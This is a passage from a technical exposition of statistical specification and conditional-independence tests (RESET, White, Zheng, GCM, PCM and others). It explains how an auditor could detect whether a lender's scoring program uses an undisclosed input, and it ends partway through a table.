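The evidence is in the squared residuals. Wooldridge points out that a sensible test for unequal variance has to use these, whereas RESET uses the residuals themselves. White's test regresses the squared residuals on the declared inputs, their squares and their cross-products, then multiplies the regression's R², the share of variation it explains, by the number of cases. In the lender's example, X² explains about a quarter of the variation in the squared residuals, so with 100 cases the statistic is around 25, well above the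 5% critical value of 5.99.

The Breusch-Pagan test works in a similar way but lets the auditor choose the variables that might explain the variance. The title of Breusch and Pagan's 1979 paper mentions "random coefficient variation", which covers cases like this one, where the slope differs between applicants. If the auditor enters income alone, however, the statistic does not grow with the sample size, because the scatter is equally wide among rich and poor applicants. She needs to include the square of income.

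If the company describes its program as deterministic, the scatter alone counts against that description, so a variance test is useful mainly when the scatter could have an innocent cause. Recording errors of a constant size in a normally distributed income would leave an even scatter around the line, as would a documented random draw of fixed size. Neither explains scatter that vanishes at average incomes and widens on both sides. That pattern could come from a hidden interaction or from an undisclosed random draw that the program scales by income.

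*The Sensitivity of Some General Checks to Omitted Variables* (Godfrey and Orme, 1994) uses large-sample theory and simulations to study how far White's variance test and his broader information matrix test can serve as general checks on a linear model. It also comments on the value of testing whether residuals are normal. In a regression, the information matrix test checks the residuals for unequal variance, skewness, and unusually heavy or light tails. Long and Trivedi found that its power to detect an excluded variable depended on how far the exclusion produced these features. An index of the form 0.6X + 0.8V produces none of them, so the information matrix test would do no better than RESET.

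A hidden yes-or-no input may be easier to see in the distribution of the residuals than in their average. If the lender adds or subtracts 5 points according to a neighbourhood flag that is independent of income, RESET and White's test each reject about 5% of the time, the rate expected with no hidden input. But every residual from the documented formula is either 5 or −5, so a histogram would show two spikes, which neither rounding nor ordinary recording errors would produce.

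### Why simulation studies disagree

Leung and Yu (2000) wrote in *How effective are the reset tests for omitted variables?* that many regarded RESET as an effective diagnostic test, especially for omitted variables. Leung and Yu analysed where the test gets its power and when it is likely to be ineffective, and illustrated its weaknesses with simulations and real data. In other simulations, results have ranged from no power to almost certain detection.

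Bland's simulation in *RESET* is the clearest case of the test failing to detect a missing input. In this standard problem from labour economics, wages depend on education and ability, ability also raises education, and the analyst has no data on ability. The true effect of education is 1, but in a sample of 1,000 people the regression without ability estimated it at 1.49, because the estimate included part of ability's effect. Bland then drew 1,000 samples of this size and applied a version of RESET that adds the square of education. The test rejected the equation in 4.3% of them, which is within sampling error of the 5% expected for a correct equation.

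Bland's variables are all normal and his wage equation is linear, so both of Wooldridge's premises hold exactly. For contrast, Bland simulated one sample of 1,000 cases with an output equal to x + 0.5x² plus noise, fitted a straight line in x, and got an F of 573. He concludes that, outside experiments, nobody can test for a variable missing from the data. This is right for his wage example but too strong as a general rule. RESET can also reject when the average of a missing variable is a nonlinear function of the included ones, although the analyst could not tell that rejection from one caused by a missing squared term.

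Ramsey and Gilbert published simulations in 1972 in which RESET's power was close to 100% against a wrong functional form but virtually zero against the omitted variable they tried. *Analysis of Tests for Two Forms of Specification Error* (Tracy, 1975), a doctoral thesis that Ramsey supervised, describes these results.

Tracy attributed the difference to how the omitted variable is related to the included ones. If it is independent of them, powers of the fitted values carry no information about it. If it is almost a linear combination of them, the regression has already absorbed most of it, leaving little for the added terms to explain. Tracy expected the test to have the most power at moderate correlations, provided that the omitted variable is also related to the squares, cubes or fourth powers of the included variables.

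That proviso matters more than the correlation. The lender's index of 0.6X + 0.8V has a moderate correlation with income, and RESET has no power against it. Tracy's own experiment shows how to predict the outcome from the design. He generated 1,000 samples each of 30, 60 and 90 cases, in which the output depended on two included variables and a third that the regression left out. There were three versions of the omitted variable:

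- One was independent of the included variables.
- Another was a weighted sum of the included variables plus a little independent variation, so that the included variables explained 98% of it.
- The third was built from the logarithms of the included variables, plus the same independent variation.

In the first two versions, the average of the omitted variable is linear in the included ones, so by Wooldridge's argument RESET should reject no more often than its size. Only the logarithms create a curve that it could detect. Tracy concluded overall that the power against an omitted variable depends on how that variable is related to the included ones, whereas the power against a wrong functional form was extremely high.

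Tracy also considered it relatively harmless to miss an omitted variable that the included ones almost determine, because adding it would make the estimates imprecise anyway. The omission matters more to an auditor. If the lender's index had a correlation of 0.95 with income, the part of it uncorrelated with income would still shift scores by a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, which would decide whether some applicants near the pass mark get a loan.

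Long and Trivedi found the most favourable result for RESET. They left one of three variables out of a regression and drew 1,000 samples at each of six sizes. RESET was "extremely powerful" once samples reached 250 cases, and the robust version was only somewhat weaker. The omitted variable was uniformly distributed between 1 and 2. Its correlation was 0.82 with one included variable, which was normally distributed, and 0.57 with the other, which followed a strongly skewed chi-squared distribution and ranged from 0 to about 15.

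These distributions rule out Wooldridge's second premise. If a variable always lies between 1 and 2, its average cannot keep rising in a straight line with variables of much wider range. It has to flatten, and with correlations this high the bend is substantial. Long and Trivedi's finding is consistent with Bland's 4.3%. Both simulations left out a variable that was strongly correlated with the included ones, and the main difference is that this relationship was curved only in Long and Trivedi's. A reader who saw only their result might easily conclude that RESET detects omitted variables in general.

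Research on systems of several equations points to the same condition. *The small sample properties of the reset test* found low power when there were many equations and the omitted variables had little correlation with the "RESET proxies", the added powers of the fitted values. *Size and Power of the RESET Test* tested eight versions with bootstrap critical values, which come from resampling the data instead of from a theoretical distribution. All eight then had the correct size, even in systems of ten equations, but power remained low in the same circumstances.

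An auditor rarely knows which of these simulations resembles her case, because she would need data on the hidden input to find out how it varies with the declared ones. But she can calculate RESET's power to detect the inputs she suspects. If she thinks a lender uses neighbourhood, for instance, public statistics may show how average neighbourhood wealth varies with income. If that relationship is nearly linear, a pass from RESET is almost no evidence that the lender ignores neighbourhood.

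### Yes-or-no decisions

Wooldridge's argument relies on the fact that averaging straight lines gives another straight line. The models that analysts fit to approvals and refusals are curves, and the average of several curves of one type need not be a curve of that type. Ramalho and Ramalho write the approval probability at given declared inputs as

E(Y|X) = ∫ G(b₀ + b₁X + b₂w) f(w|X) dw.

G is again the assumed curve, and f(w|X) is the distribution of the hidden input among people with declared inputs X. The integral averages the approval probability over everyone with the same X. In a linear regression, omitting an input that is unrelated to X leaves the line straight and its slope unchanged, but here the average generally differs from G(b₀ + b₁X), even if the hidden input is independent of X.

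The lender's decisions happen to be an exception. With the index 0.6X + 0.8V, the program approves an applicant if 13X + 4V is at least 0, which at a given income has probability Φ(3.25X). This is exactly a probit in income, as it would be with an independent index, so RESET has nothing to detect. Overall, 9.5% of the program's decisions contradict the documented cut at X = 0, compared with 14.8% if the index were independent of income. The rate is lower because an index that tends to rise with income agrees with the documented rule more often.

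The exception depends on the normal distribution of V. Suppose instead that the hidden index is a flag, equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of income. The program approves applicants with the favourable flag if X is at least −0.5 and the others if X is at least 0.5. The approval probability is 0 below −0.5, one half between −0.5 and 0.5, and 1 above 0.5. No probit in income has these steps, so with 1,000 decisions, RESET with a square and a cube would almost always reject. If the auditor had the scores instead, RESET would reject in only 5% of samples, because the average score would still be 50 + 10X. A test of functional form can thus have more power with less detailed outputs, although with the scores the auditor would see the hidden flag in the residuals at once.

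Omitting an unrelated input can also change the coefficients of a yes-or-no model. If the approval probability is Φ(b₀ + b₁X + b₂Z), and Z is standard normal and independent of X, averaging over Z gives

Φ((b₀ + b₁X)/√(1 + b₂²)).

The curve is still a probit, but all its coefficients are smaller. With b₂ = 1, the auditor would estimate an income coefficient about 71% as large as the true one. RESET would miss this too. If the company had published b₁, comparing it with the estimate would reveal the gap. The same comparison cannot reveal a hidden input in a linear score when that input is unrelated to the declared ones.

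Ramalho and Ramalho measured RESET's power in a case where the hidden input does change the curve's shape. Their model had two declared inputs, one normally distributed and one yes-or-no, each with a coefficient of 1. The hidden input was independent of the normally distributed one and had a strongly skewed distribution, a shifted exponential with variance 1. They raised its coefficient in steps from 0 to 2.5. As a benchmark, they used a direct test, which adds the hidden input to the model and checks whether it matters.

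RESET was consistent in this setting, meaning its power approaches 100% as the number of cases grows. But it was far less powerful than the direct test, and Ramalho and Ramalho call the possible loss of power "enormous". Of all the errors they simulated, RESET compared worst with a test designed to detect the specific error when an unrelated input was omitted. Power was lower for the logit, whose shape changes little when an unrelated input is missing. In some settings power even fell when the hidden input's coefficient became very large.

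The skewed distribution probably helped RESET, since it makes the approval curve asymmetric, and the squared index can pick up asymmetry. With a normal hidden input and a probit, the same experiment would have given a 5% rejection rate at every coefficient and sample size.

A rejection is also harder to interpret for decisions than for scores, because the auditor usually has to choose the curve G herself. Ramalho and Ramalho found that RESET can reject because the analyst fitted the wrong curve. It detected the wrong curve more often when one curve had much heavier tails than the other, and less often when the two curves were a logit and a probit. If an auditor fits a logit to the lender's decisions, the true curve Φ(3.25X) differs slightly from hers, and with enough cases RESET will reject. Switching to a probit would remove the rejection, but the neighbourhood index would still affect the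 decisions.

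## Flexible tests and the need for a documented formula

RESET can miss a wrong formula even when no input is hidden. Suppose the lender's score is 50 + 10X + 7.07 sin(4X). As income rises, the score swings about 7 points above and below the documented line, repeating every 1.6 standard deviations of income. A table that awards points by income band could produce a similar pattern if the points rose and fell from band to band. The swings have a standard deviation of 5 points, as large as the effect of the neighbourhood index, but a cubic curve explains less than 0.02% of their variation. With 1,000 cases, RESET rejects the documented line in about 6% of samples, barely more often than it would reject a correct formula.

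Tests that use other polynomial terms miss other departures. Castle and Hendry proposed a test that adds functions of the inputs' principal components. They note that its quadratic version has no power to detect a product of two inputs if the inputs are uncorrelated and the product is the only nonlinear term. It also misses a curve whose second derivative is zero but whose third is not, so their full test includes cubes and exponential terms. Yu notes in *Chapter 6. Additional Topics on Linear Regression* that RESET is particularly powerful when the output is a smooth curve in one weighted sum of the inputs, because powers of the fitted values approximate such a curve. Yu adds that any test of a few chosen functions of the inputs can detect only some departures, and that detecting all of them essentially takes infinitely many conditions.

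### Tests that can detect any departure

Let g(X) be the documented formula with its best-fitting coefficients, and let e = Y − g(X) be the residual. If the formula gives the correct average output at every X, then E(e|X) = 0 at every X, so E[e·w(X)] = 0 for every function w. RESET checks this equation for two functions, the square and the cube of the fitted value.

Bierens (1990), in *A Consistent Conditional Moment Test of Functional Form*, showed how to convert such a check into a test that is consistent against all departures, so it detects any of them given enough cases. His test uses a family of exponential functions. With a single input that has a bounded range, the quantity it estimates is

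M(t) = E[e·exp(tX)], for every t in an interval around zero.

If M(t) is zero throughout the interval, all its derivatives at t = 0 are also zero. The kth derivative at t = 0 is E(eXᵏ), so the residual is uncorrelated with every power of X. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, so the residual is uncorrelated with every function of X, including its own average given X, E(e|X). The mean of E(e|X)² is therefore zero, so the formula is right at essentially every X. If X is unbounded, it must first be transformed to a bounded range.

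The auditor has to search for the largest violation over infinitely many values of t. Bierens proposed drawing some values at random. Zheng (1996) objected in *A consistent test of functional form via nonparametric estimation techniques* that researchers who draw different values may reach different conclusions about the same model.

An auditor also can't infer from a test's consistency how many cases it needs. If she applies exponential weights directly to income in the sine example, she needs roughly 400,000 cases before the estimated violation averages two standard errors, even at the best value of t. Sang, Lin and Zhu (2026), in *Spectral Regularization for Regression Specification Testing*, describe a similar weakness in a modern test related to Bierens's. Its population value is positive for every departure, but it puts almost no weight on some shapes of departure. They even out the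 weights using extra records that contain inputs but no outputs. An auditor might well have such records, for example from a public survey of incomes.

Zheng's own test looks at cases that are close together. It estimates

E[e·E(e|X)·p(X)] = E[E(e|X)²·p(X)],

where p(X) is the density of the inputs, which is high where cases are common. The right-hand side averages a square multiplied by a positive number, so it is zero only if E(e|X) is zero. The estimate from n cases with m inputs is

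V = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ (1/hᵐ) K((Xᵢ − Xⱼ)/h) eᵢeⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of different cases. The kernel K gives a high weight to pairs with similar inputs, and the bandwidth h sets how similar they must be. If the formula is right, neighbouring residuals are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, and their products average zero. If it is wrong, neighbours tend to miss in the same direction and the products average more than zero. Zheng showed that V divided by its estimated standard deviation approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples when the formula is right, even if the error variance differs between cases.

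In the sine example, with 100 cases and a bandwidth of 0.2 standard deviations of income, Zheng's statistic averages about 20, compared with a 5% critical value of 1.64. With a bandwidth of 1, it averages close to zero, because each applicant's neighbours then include people both above and below the documented line. Scheidegger, Londschien and Bühlmann (2026) point out in *Machine-Learning-Powered Specification Testing in Linear Instrumental Variable Models* that there are no clear guidelines for choosing the bandwidth, and that such kernel methods suit only a small number of inputs.

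When a model has many inputs, few applicants are similar on all of them. Among 1,000 applicants, about 138,000 pairs have incomes within half a standard deviation of each other. If the auditor requires the same closeness on ten independent, normally distributed inputs, she should expect about one pair.

### Predicting the residuals

Machine-learning models can look for patterns across many inputs without relying on close neighbours. If such a model can predict the formula's residuals from the declared inputs, the formula has missed something. This test, called residual prediction, has six steps.

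1. The auditor splits her cases at random into two halves, A and B.
2. She fits the documented formula to half A and computes the residuals.
3. She trains a flexible model, such as a random forest (an average of many decision trees), to predict these residuals from the declared inputs.
4. She fits the documented formula to half B, computes the residuals there, and uses the trained model to predict them.
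5. She removes from the predictions whatever the formula's own terms could reproduce. Otherwise, small errors in the estimated coefficients could look like a missed pattern.
6. She multiplies each remaining prediction w by the actual residual e, adds up the products, and divides by their estimated standard deviation: T = Σwe / √(Σw²e²). At the 5% level, she rejects the formula if T exceeds 1.64.

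The split is essential because a random forest can closely fit the residuals it was trained on even if they are noise. If the auditor tested on the half used for training, she would reject almost any formula. With n cases in half B, T averages roughly r√n, where r is the correlation between predictions and residuals. If r is 0.1, half B must contain about 270 cases for the test to have a 50% chance of rejecting the formula.

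Residual prediction can detect the added term X₁² − X₂² that RESET missed, where X₁ is income and X₂ is savings. A forest trained on half A can learn that residuals are mostly positive for applicants with extreme incomes and average savings, and mostly negative for those with average incomes and extreme savings. The same pattern appears in half B.

Janková, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models*, proved two results about a test of this kind for generalised linear models, in which the average output is a known curve applied to a weighted sum of inputs, as in linear and logistic regression. There may be more inputs than cases, provided that only a few inputs matter. If the model is correct, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, whichever machine-learning method the analyst uses. A poor choice of method therefore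 reduces power but doesn't cause extra false accusations. If the model is wrong, T shifts by an amount that depends on how well the learned pattern matches the signal left in the residuals. If the method learns nothing useful from half A, the test has no power, however wrong the formula is.

In simulations with 300 cases and ten inputs, Janková and colleagues added squares or products of inputs to a logistic model. Their test used only half of the cases to compute T, yet in most settings it was much more powerful than the standard alternatives, including two versions of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. Those two versions group cases by predicted probability, so they miss errors that cancel out among cases with the same prediction. RESET has a similar weakness.

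The correction in step 5 matters especially when the auditor fits the formula with a method that shrinks coefficients, as analysts often do when there are many inputs. *Locally Robust Kernel Specification Tests for Conditional Moment Restrictions* (Escanciano, 2026) simulated a correct linear model fitted this way. At the 5% level, a test without a full correction for the shrinkage rejected the model in up to 17.7% of samples, while Escanciano's corrected test rejected it in 5.7% to 6.6%.

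Scheidegger and colleagues extended residual prediction to regressions with instruments. An instrument is a variable related to a problematic input but not to the error in the equation. An auditor whose income figures contain random errors could use a second, independently recorded income as an instrument for the first. This would help when the neighbourhood index rises with income and recording errors shrink the estimated slope from 13 to the documented 10. With the instrument, the estimate returns to 13 in large samples, which contradicts the documented 10.

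The usual specification test for such regressions, the Sargan–Hansen test, needs more instruments than problematic inputs. With equal numbers, the residuals are uncorrelated with the instruments by construction, so the test has nothing to check. The test by Scheidegger and colleagues still works in that case because it also checks for nonlinear patterns, but it requires the stronger assumption that the error averages zero at every value of the instruments. It has versions for unequal variances, repeated records from the same person and instruments only weakly related to the inputs.

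Scheidegger and colleagues state that "there exist misspecifications for which our test has no power", and prove that this happens whenever the average output given the instruments is a linear function of the average inputs given the instruments. The lender's index meets this condition if incomes and recording errors are normally distributed. At each value of the second income record, the average score is exactly what a slope of 13 predicts, so no machine-learning model can predict the residuals from that record. The problem can be detected only by comparing that slope with the published coefficient of 10.

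### Why a more flexible test does not help

The tests by Bierens, Zheng and Janková and colleagues differ in how they choose the function w, but they all multiply residuals by functions of the declared inputs. For any such function,

E[w(X)(Y − g(X))] = E[w(X)(E(Y|X) − g(X))].

The right-hand side depends on the output only through its average at each X. If a hidden input leaves that average within the documented family of formulas, the best-fitting g equals E(Y|X), and the expression is zero for every w. Wooldridge's argument about RESET therefore applies to all of these tests. With the index 0.6X + 0.8V, the residual from the fitted line is 4V, which no learning algorithm could predict from income, even with unlimited data.

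Published coefficients help here, as they did with RESET. If the auditor tests the published formula, 50 + 10X, instead of fitting her own line, the residual becomes 3X + 4V, which has a correlation of 0.6 with income. With 100 cases in half B, T would average about 6.

Escanciano proved that his test is insensitive to small departures that can be fitted by the family of formulas the tested description allows, and that it can detect every other kind. In one simulation, he tested the same data against two families. The output depended on two inputs and contained the term sin(2X₁ + 2X₂), an interaction, meaning that the effect of each input depends on the other. When the family contained only sums of separate functions of X₁ and X₂, the test rejected it in 75.6% of samples of 200 and 99.5% of samples of 400. When the family also allowed interactions, the rejection rate stayed near 5%.

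A company chooses this family when it writes its documentation. If the company describes a sum of separate effects, an auditor with 400 such cases would almost certainly detect the interaction. If the company says only that the effects may interact, the same data would not contradict its description.

A list of inputs X without a formula allows every function of X. Zheng notes at the start of his derivation that some function g with E(Y|X) = g(X) exists whenever the average size of the output is finite. Any real scoring program meets this condition, even if it uses a hidden input. A program that used only the declared inputs could compute g(X) and produce the same averages as the one with the hidden input. A test of averages therefore cannot reject the list, however many cases it uses and however good the learning algorithm is. Two applicants with the same declared inputs but different scores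 could still refute the list, but that check compares individual scores instead of averages.

An auditor who has only a list of disclosed inputs might fit a surrogate model and test that instead. *SPARK* (2026) proposes a residual-projection test that applies to black-box learning methods as well as traditional formulas, so it could check a random forest that imitates the lender's scores. A rejection would mean that the forest misses part of the average score, which the auditor could fix with a better model. A pass would mean only that the forest describes the average well, which it would do just as well if the average included the typical effect of a hidden neighbourhood index.

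### Claims that fall short of a formula

Documentation often includes claims about how inputs affect the output but no formula. An auditor can still test such a claim, because if it is true and the list of declared inputs is complete, the average score at each combination of declared input values must also satisfy it. A violation can come from a hidden input or from a wrong description of the declared inputs.

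One such claim is additivity, meaning that each input contributes points independently of the others. The documentation of COMPAS includes an additive equation for one of its scores. Suppose the lender documents a score that adds points for income to points for savings. Applicants with low income and low savings have an average score of 40. Those with only high income average 55, and those with only high savings average 50. Additivity implies an average of 55 + 50 − 40 = 65 for applicants with both, but their actual average is 70.

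A hidden input can cause the extra 5 points even if its own effect is additive. The program might add 10 points for living in a certain district, home to half of the applicants with both high income and high savings and to none of the others. But if the district contained 10% of the applicants with neither, 30% of those with only high income, 20% of those with only high savings and 40% of those with both, the group averages would be 41, 58, 52 and 69. These are additive, since 58 + 52 − 41 = 69, so the test would miss the district's effect.

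The lender may instead state the sign of an effect, for instance that holding a savings account raises the score. Among applicants with the same income, those without an account average 60 and those with one average 57. If each group has 100 people and scores within it have a standard deviation of 5, the difference of −3 is more than four standard errors below zero. The lender's statement could still be true if its program adds 2 points for an account but subtracts an average of 5 because of the neighbourhoods where account holders live. In that case the stated sign is right, but the list of inputs is incomplete because it omits neighbourhood.

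Monotonicity extends this to a whole range, as in the claim that the score never falls as income rises. The alternative is that the average score falls between some income and a higher one. *Testing convex hypotheses on the mean of a Gaussian vector* develops tests that compare the averages of neighbouring groups of cases, and covers claims that a function is positive, monotone or convex. *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models* (2012) extends monotonicity tests to several inputs.

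Suppose the lender's program computes 50 + 10X and adds 5 undisclosed points for members of a public support scheme. Only people with incomes below X = 0.5 can join, and 80% of them do. The average score is 54 + 4 = 58 at X = 0.4 but 56 at X = 0.6. This drop contradicts the claim, even though 50 + 10X always rises with income. The index 0.6X + 0.8V would easily pass the same test, because it makes the average score rise faster with income than the documentation implies.

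An auditor can test an upper limit the same way as a sign, since the limit minus the average score must never be negative. Suppose the lender says that no score exceeds 65, but its program caps only the points for income and then adds 5Z for the neighbourhood. Applicants with X = 1.5 reach the cap exactly, so if their neighbourhood index averages 0.4, their scores average 67. With 25 such applicants and a standard deviation of 4 points, the average is 2.5 standard errors above the limit.

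For a deterministic program, the auditor should check individual scores first, because a single accurately recorded score of 68 refutes the limit. This check can find a violation that the test of averages misses. If the index were normally distributed with a mean of zero among these applicants, their average score would be exactly 65, but about half would score higher.

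## Testing a suspected input that the auditor can measure

An auditor often suspects a particular undisclosed input, such as a neighbourhood index. If the records include applicants' postcodes, she can look up the index for each case and add it to her regression. RESET and the flexible tests do not use this information.

The added-variable test fits

S = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Z

and checks whether b₂ differs from zero. At the 5% level, the auditor rejects if the estimate is more than about two standard errors from zero. Take the index that rises with income, Z = 0.6X + 0.8V, which RESET cannot detect at any sample size. The program computes 50 + 10X + 5Z, so the regression recovers the coefficients 10 and 5 almost exactly. With 100 cases and scores in whole points, the standard error of b₂ is about 0.04, so the estimate is more than 100 standard errors from zero.

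The auditor's index will rarely match the lender's. If hers equals the lender's plus an independent error with variance 0.36, b₂ falls to 3.2 and its standard error rises to 0.24, but the estimate is still 13 standard errors from zero. Such errors weaken the test but do not cause false alarms, because a noisy measure of an irrelevant variable is also irrelevant.

When the auditor can measure a suspected input, such as neighbourhood, a test of averages can also reject a list of inputs that comes without a formula. If income is the model's only input, applicants with the same income will have the same average score in every neighbourhood, whatever the formula.

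Testing many suspected inputs raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests 20 unrelated inputs at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one. She should name the inputs in advance and use a stricter level for each, such as 0.25%.

### False alarms from a curved formula

The added-variable test assumes that the score changes linearly with income. Suppose instead that the lender stops awarding points for income above the average and does not use neighbourhood. The auditor has 100 applicants at each of three incomes and suspects that living in a certain expensive district affects the score.

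| Income X | Score | Share living in the district |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 40 | 10% |
| 0 | 50 | 10% |
| 1 | 50 | 70% |

The best straight line through the scores predicts 41.7, 46.7 and 51.7, which is too high at both ends and too low in the middle. A straight line through the resident shares predicts 0%, 30% and 60%, which is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. There are therefore more residents than predicted where scores are lower than predicted. As a result, the regression gives b₂ = −2.2, about six standard errors from zero, even though residents and non-residents with the same income have identical scores.

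This false alarm requires both the lender's use of income and the relationship between the suspect and income to be curved, so correlation alone is not enough to cause it. If the average of Z follows a straight line in X, b₂ is zero in large samples however the lender transforms income. The index 0.6X + 0.8V has a straight-line average, so it would not cause a false alarm here, and RESET cannot detect it for the same reason. A yes-or-no suspect such as a district is riskier, because its average is a share, which cannot keep rising in a straight line.

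Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*, warn that a poor linear approximation can make an unimportant variable look important or an important one look unimportant. They suggest that poor linear approximations are the norm in modern data. The same objection arises in the dispute over race in COMPAS scores. In this example, adding X² to the regression would remove the false alarm, but with many inputs the auditor would have to guess which terms to add.

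### Testing without a formula

A test of conditional independence avoids this guesswork. The score and the neighbourhood are conditionally independent given income if applicants with the same income have the same distribution of scores in every neighbourhood. Conditional mean independence requires only that their average score be the same. Lundborg and colleagues note that the two conditions are equivalent for yes-or-no outputs.

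Econometricians developed tests of the average in the 1990s. Fan and Li's 1996 test resembles Zheng's, with two changes. The auditor takes residuals from a flexible regression of the score on income alone, so she needs no formula. She then checks whether applicants who are similar in both income and neighbourhood have residuals of the same sign. Lee and Ullah (2001), in *Nonparametric Bootstrap Specification Testing in Econometric Models*, simulated this test with an omitted variable that had a correlation of 0.71 with the included one. They set the critical value with a bootstrap, computing the statistic on sets of artificial outputs that did not depend on the omitted variable. At the 5% level, the test gave false alarms in 3.5% to 5.8% of samples. With 50 cases, one bootstrap version detected the omitted variable in 99% of samples at one bandwidth but 26% at a bandwidth a tenth as wide.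 Dacuycuy (2005), in *A note on the comparative performance of the Zheng and Elisson-Elisson tests*, found that a rival test by Ellison and Ellison detected omitted variables better than Zheng's in finite samples.

Such tests compare neighbouring cases, so they work poorly when there are many inputs. The generalised covariance measure (GCM) uses predictions instead. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) defines it as follows.

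1. The auditor predicts the score from the declared inputs with any regression method, and keeps the residuals.
2. She predicts the suspect from the declared inputs, and keeps those residuals too.
3. She multiplies the two residuals for each case to get R.
4. She computes T = √n × (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R), and rejects at the 5% level if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

If the index is 0.6X + 0.8V, the score's residual is 4V and the index's residual is 0.8V. Their product is 3.2V², which averages 3.2, so T averages about 7 with 100 cases.

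Neither regression has to predict very accurately, because their errors multiply. Shah and Peters require the product of the two mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n. If each mean squared error is 1% of the corresponding residual variance, the errors shift T by at most about 0.3 with 1,000 cases. With 100,000 cases, the same errors could shift it by up to about 3, so larger samples need more accurate regressions.

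A truthful deterministic program breaks another condition of their proof, that the score must still vary among cases with the same declared inputs. If the program uses only income, the auditor's score residuals are just her surrogate's errors. Suppose her neighbourhood predictions have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and her score errors are proportional to them. With 1,000 cases, T then averages about 4, whether the score errors are typically 1 point or 0.01 points. She should therefore also estimate the effect in points, by dividing the mean of R by the variance of the neighbourhood residuals. With the 0.01-point errors, this effect would be less than 0.002 points.

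The GCM can also miss a hidden input. Suppose the program adds 5XZ, where X is income and Z is a neighbourhood index independent of income. A better neighbourhood then raises scores for the rich and lowers them for the poor, so the products of the residuals average zero and the GCM rejects in about 5% of large samples. A weighted version can detect this input by giving rich and poor applicants weights of opposite sign. If the program instead adds 5(Z² − 1)/√2, no weighting by income would detect it, because the score and the index are uncorrelated at every income.

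Lundborg and colleagues designed the projected covariance measure, or PCM, for such cases. The auditor splits her records in half. On one half, she trains a model to predict scores from income and neighbourhood together, then subtracts the part of its predictions that income alone can explain. The remainder, which may have any shape, estimates how neighbourhood changes the average score. On the other half, she applies the GCM with this estimate in place of the suspected input, and rejects only if T is large and positive. If her model learned the curve 5(Z² − 1)/√2 exactly, T would average about 6 with 500 cases in the second half. Different splits can lead to different conclusions, so Lundborg and colleagues recommend averaging T over several splits.

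### The Shah–Peters theorem

These tests all rely on the auditor's regressions being accurate enough. Shah and Peters proved that some such assumption is unavoidable when the declared inputs are continuous. Their result covers every distribution of the output Y, the suspect Z and the declared inputs X that has a joint density. At any sample size, if a test rejects with probability at most α under every such distribution in which Y and Z are independent given X, it also rejects with probability at most α under every one in which they are dependent given X. A test at the 5% level therefore has at most 5% power against any hidden input, which the auditor could match by ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. The result still holds when the variables are restricted to a bounded range.

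The proof encodes the suspected input in a declared input. It starts with a distribution in which the score depends on neighbourhood at a given income. It then rounds the neighbourhood index to finitely many digits and appends those digits to the income figure, far beyond the decimal places that matter. Every record changes by a tiny amount, so a test that often rejected on the original data will almost always give the same result on the new data. But the new income, known to enough decimal places, now reveals the neighbourhood, so neighbourhood adds no information and conditional independence holds. The test therefore rejects a true hypothesis too often.

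*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two variables both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. The two look strongly related and the third looks irrelevant, unless the analyst knows which digit to check. A lender's income data are unlikely to contain such a digit, but a declared "application number" might. If its last digits encode the branch, a program could use the branch while reading only declared inputs. An auditor whose regression treats the number as a smooth quantity would then wrongly conclude that the list of declared inputs is incomplete.

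A score that is an exact function of its inputs has no joint density with them, so the theorem does not strictly cover deterministic programs, but a simpler argument does. If no two applicants have exactly the same income, some function of income alone reproduces every score in the records. The auditor therefore cannot show from the records that the list omits an input without assuming that similar incomes get similar scores, at least over most of the income range.

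### Assumptions that restore power

The theorem does not apply if the declared inputs take only a few values. The auditor can then shuffle the neighbourhoods many times among applicants with identical declared inputs, and see how often the shuffled data show as strong a relationship as the real data. This controls false alarms at any sample size if the cases are independent. Grouping a continuous income into bands does not control them in the same way, because income still varies within each band. If the score is 50 + 10X and the index is 0.6X + 0.8V, their correlation is about 0.2 among applicants with X between 0 and 1. With 300 such applicants, the auditor would usually reject a truthful list.

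The GCM and PCM instead assume that the regressions can learn the relevant averages. A study by He and colleagues examined what happens when they do not, using a family of kernel tests that nearly includes the GCM. In one simulation, a test at the 5% level gave false alarms in 21% of samples when the regressions and the dependence being tested involved the same input, and in 10% when they involved different inputs. Tuning the test for maximum power could produce more false alarms, because the tuning picked up patterns left by regression errors. Splitting the sample does not by itself solve the problem, but in another simulation, raising the number of training cases from 200 to 1,000 kept false alarms under control.

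An auditor doesn't need to estimate how the suspected input, here neighbourhood, is distributed at each value of the declared inputs if she already knows it. This is the "model-X" assumption. Without looking at the scores, she draws an artificial neighbourhood for every applicant from that distribution and recomputes her statistic. She does this 999 times. If the real statistic is among the 50 largest of the 1,000, she rejects, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that scores are independent of neighbourhood given the declared inputs. If the distribution is correct, the test is valid for any scoring program and any sample size. A distribution taken from a census may not fit, because a census describes residents, not loan applicants, and a lender that advertises in certain districts will attract a different mix.

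*Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) applies model-X to black-box models. It compares a model's prediction error when given the real feature with its error when given an artificial substitute. An auditor cannot do this directly with an undisclosed input, because the deployed system has no field where she can enter the substitute. She would have to train a surrogate that takes the suspected input, and the result would then be about the recorded scores, as with the GCM.

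If the model's formula is published, such as S = 50 + 10X, the auditor can calculate the residuals from it without running a regression, then correlate them with the suspected input. Even when the residuals alone show that the formula is wrong, the correlation may suggest which input is missing.

### What a significant suspect may mean

Suppose the coefficient on neighbourhood is significant, and a more flexible regression has ruled out a curved income scale as the explanation. The program may use neighbourhood, or it may use another undisclosed input correlated with neighbourhood, such as the age of the applicant's phone. A third possibility is that it uses only income, and the coefficient comes from errors in the auditor's income records.

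The table gives an example of each, with Z = 0.6X + 0.8V and 100 cases. The phone variable W has the same form as Z, and the parts of W and Z that income does not explain have a correlation of 0.7. In the last row, the recorded incomes contain independent errors with variance 0.25.

| Score | Income records | Coefficient on neighbourhood (standard error) | Remaining scatter, in points | Is "income" a complete list? |
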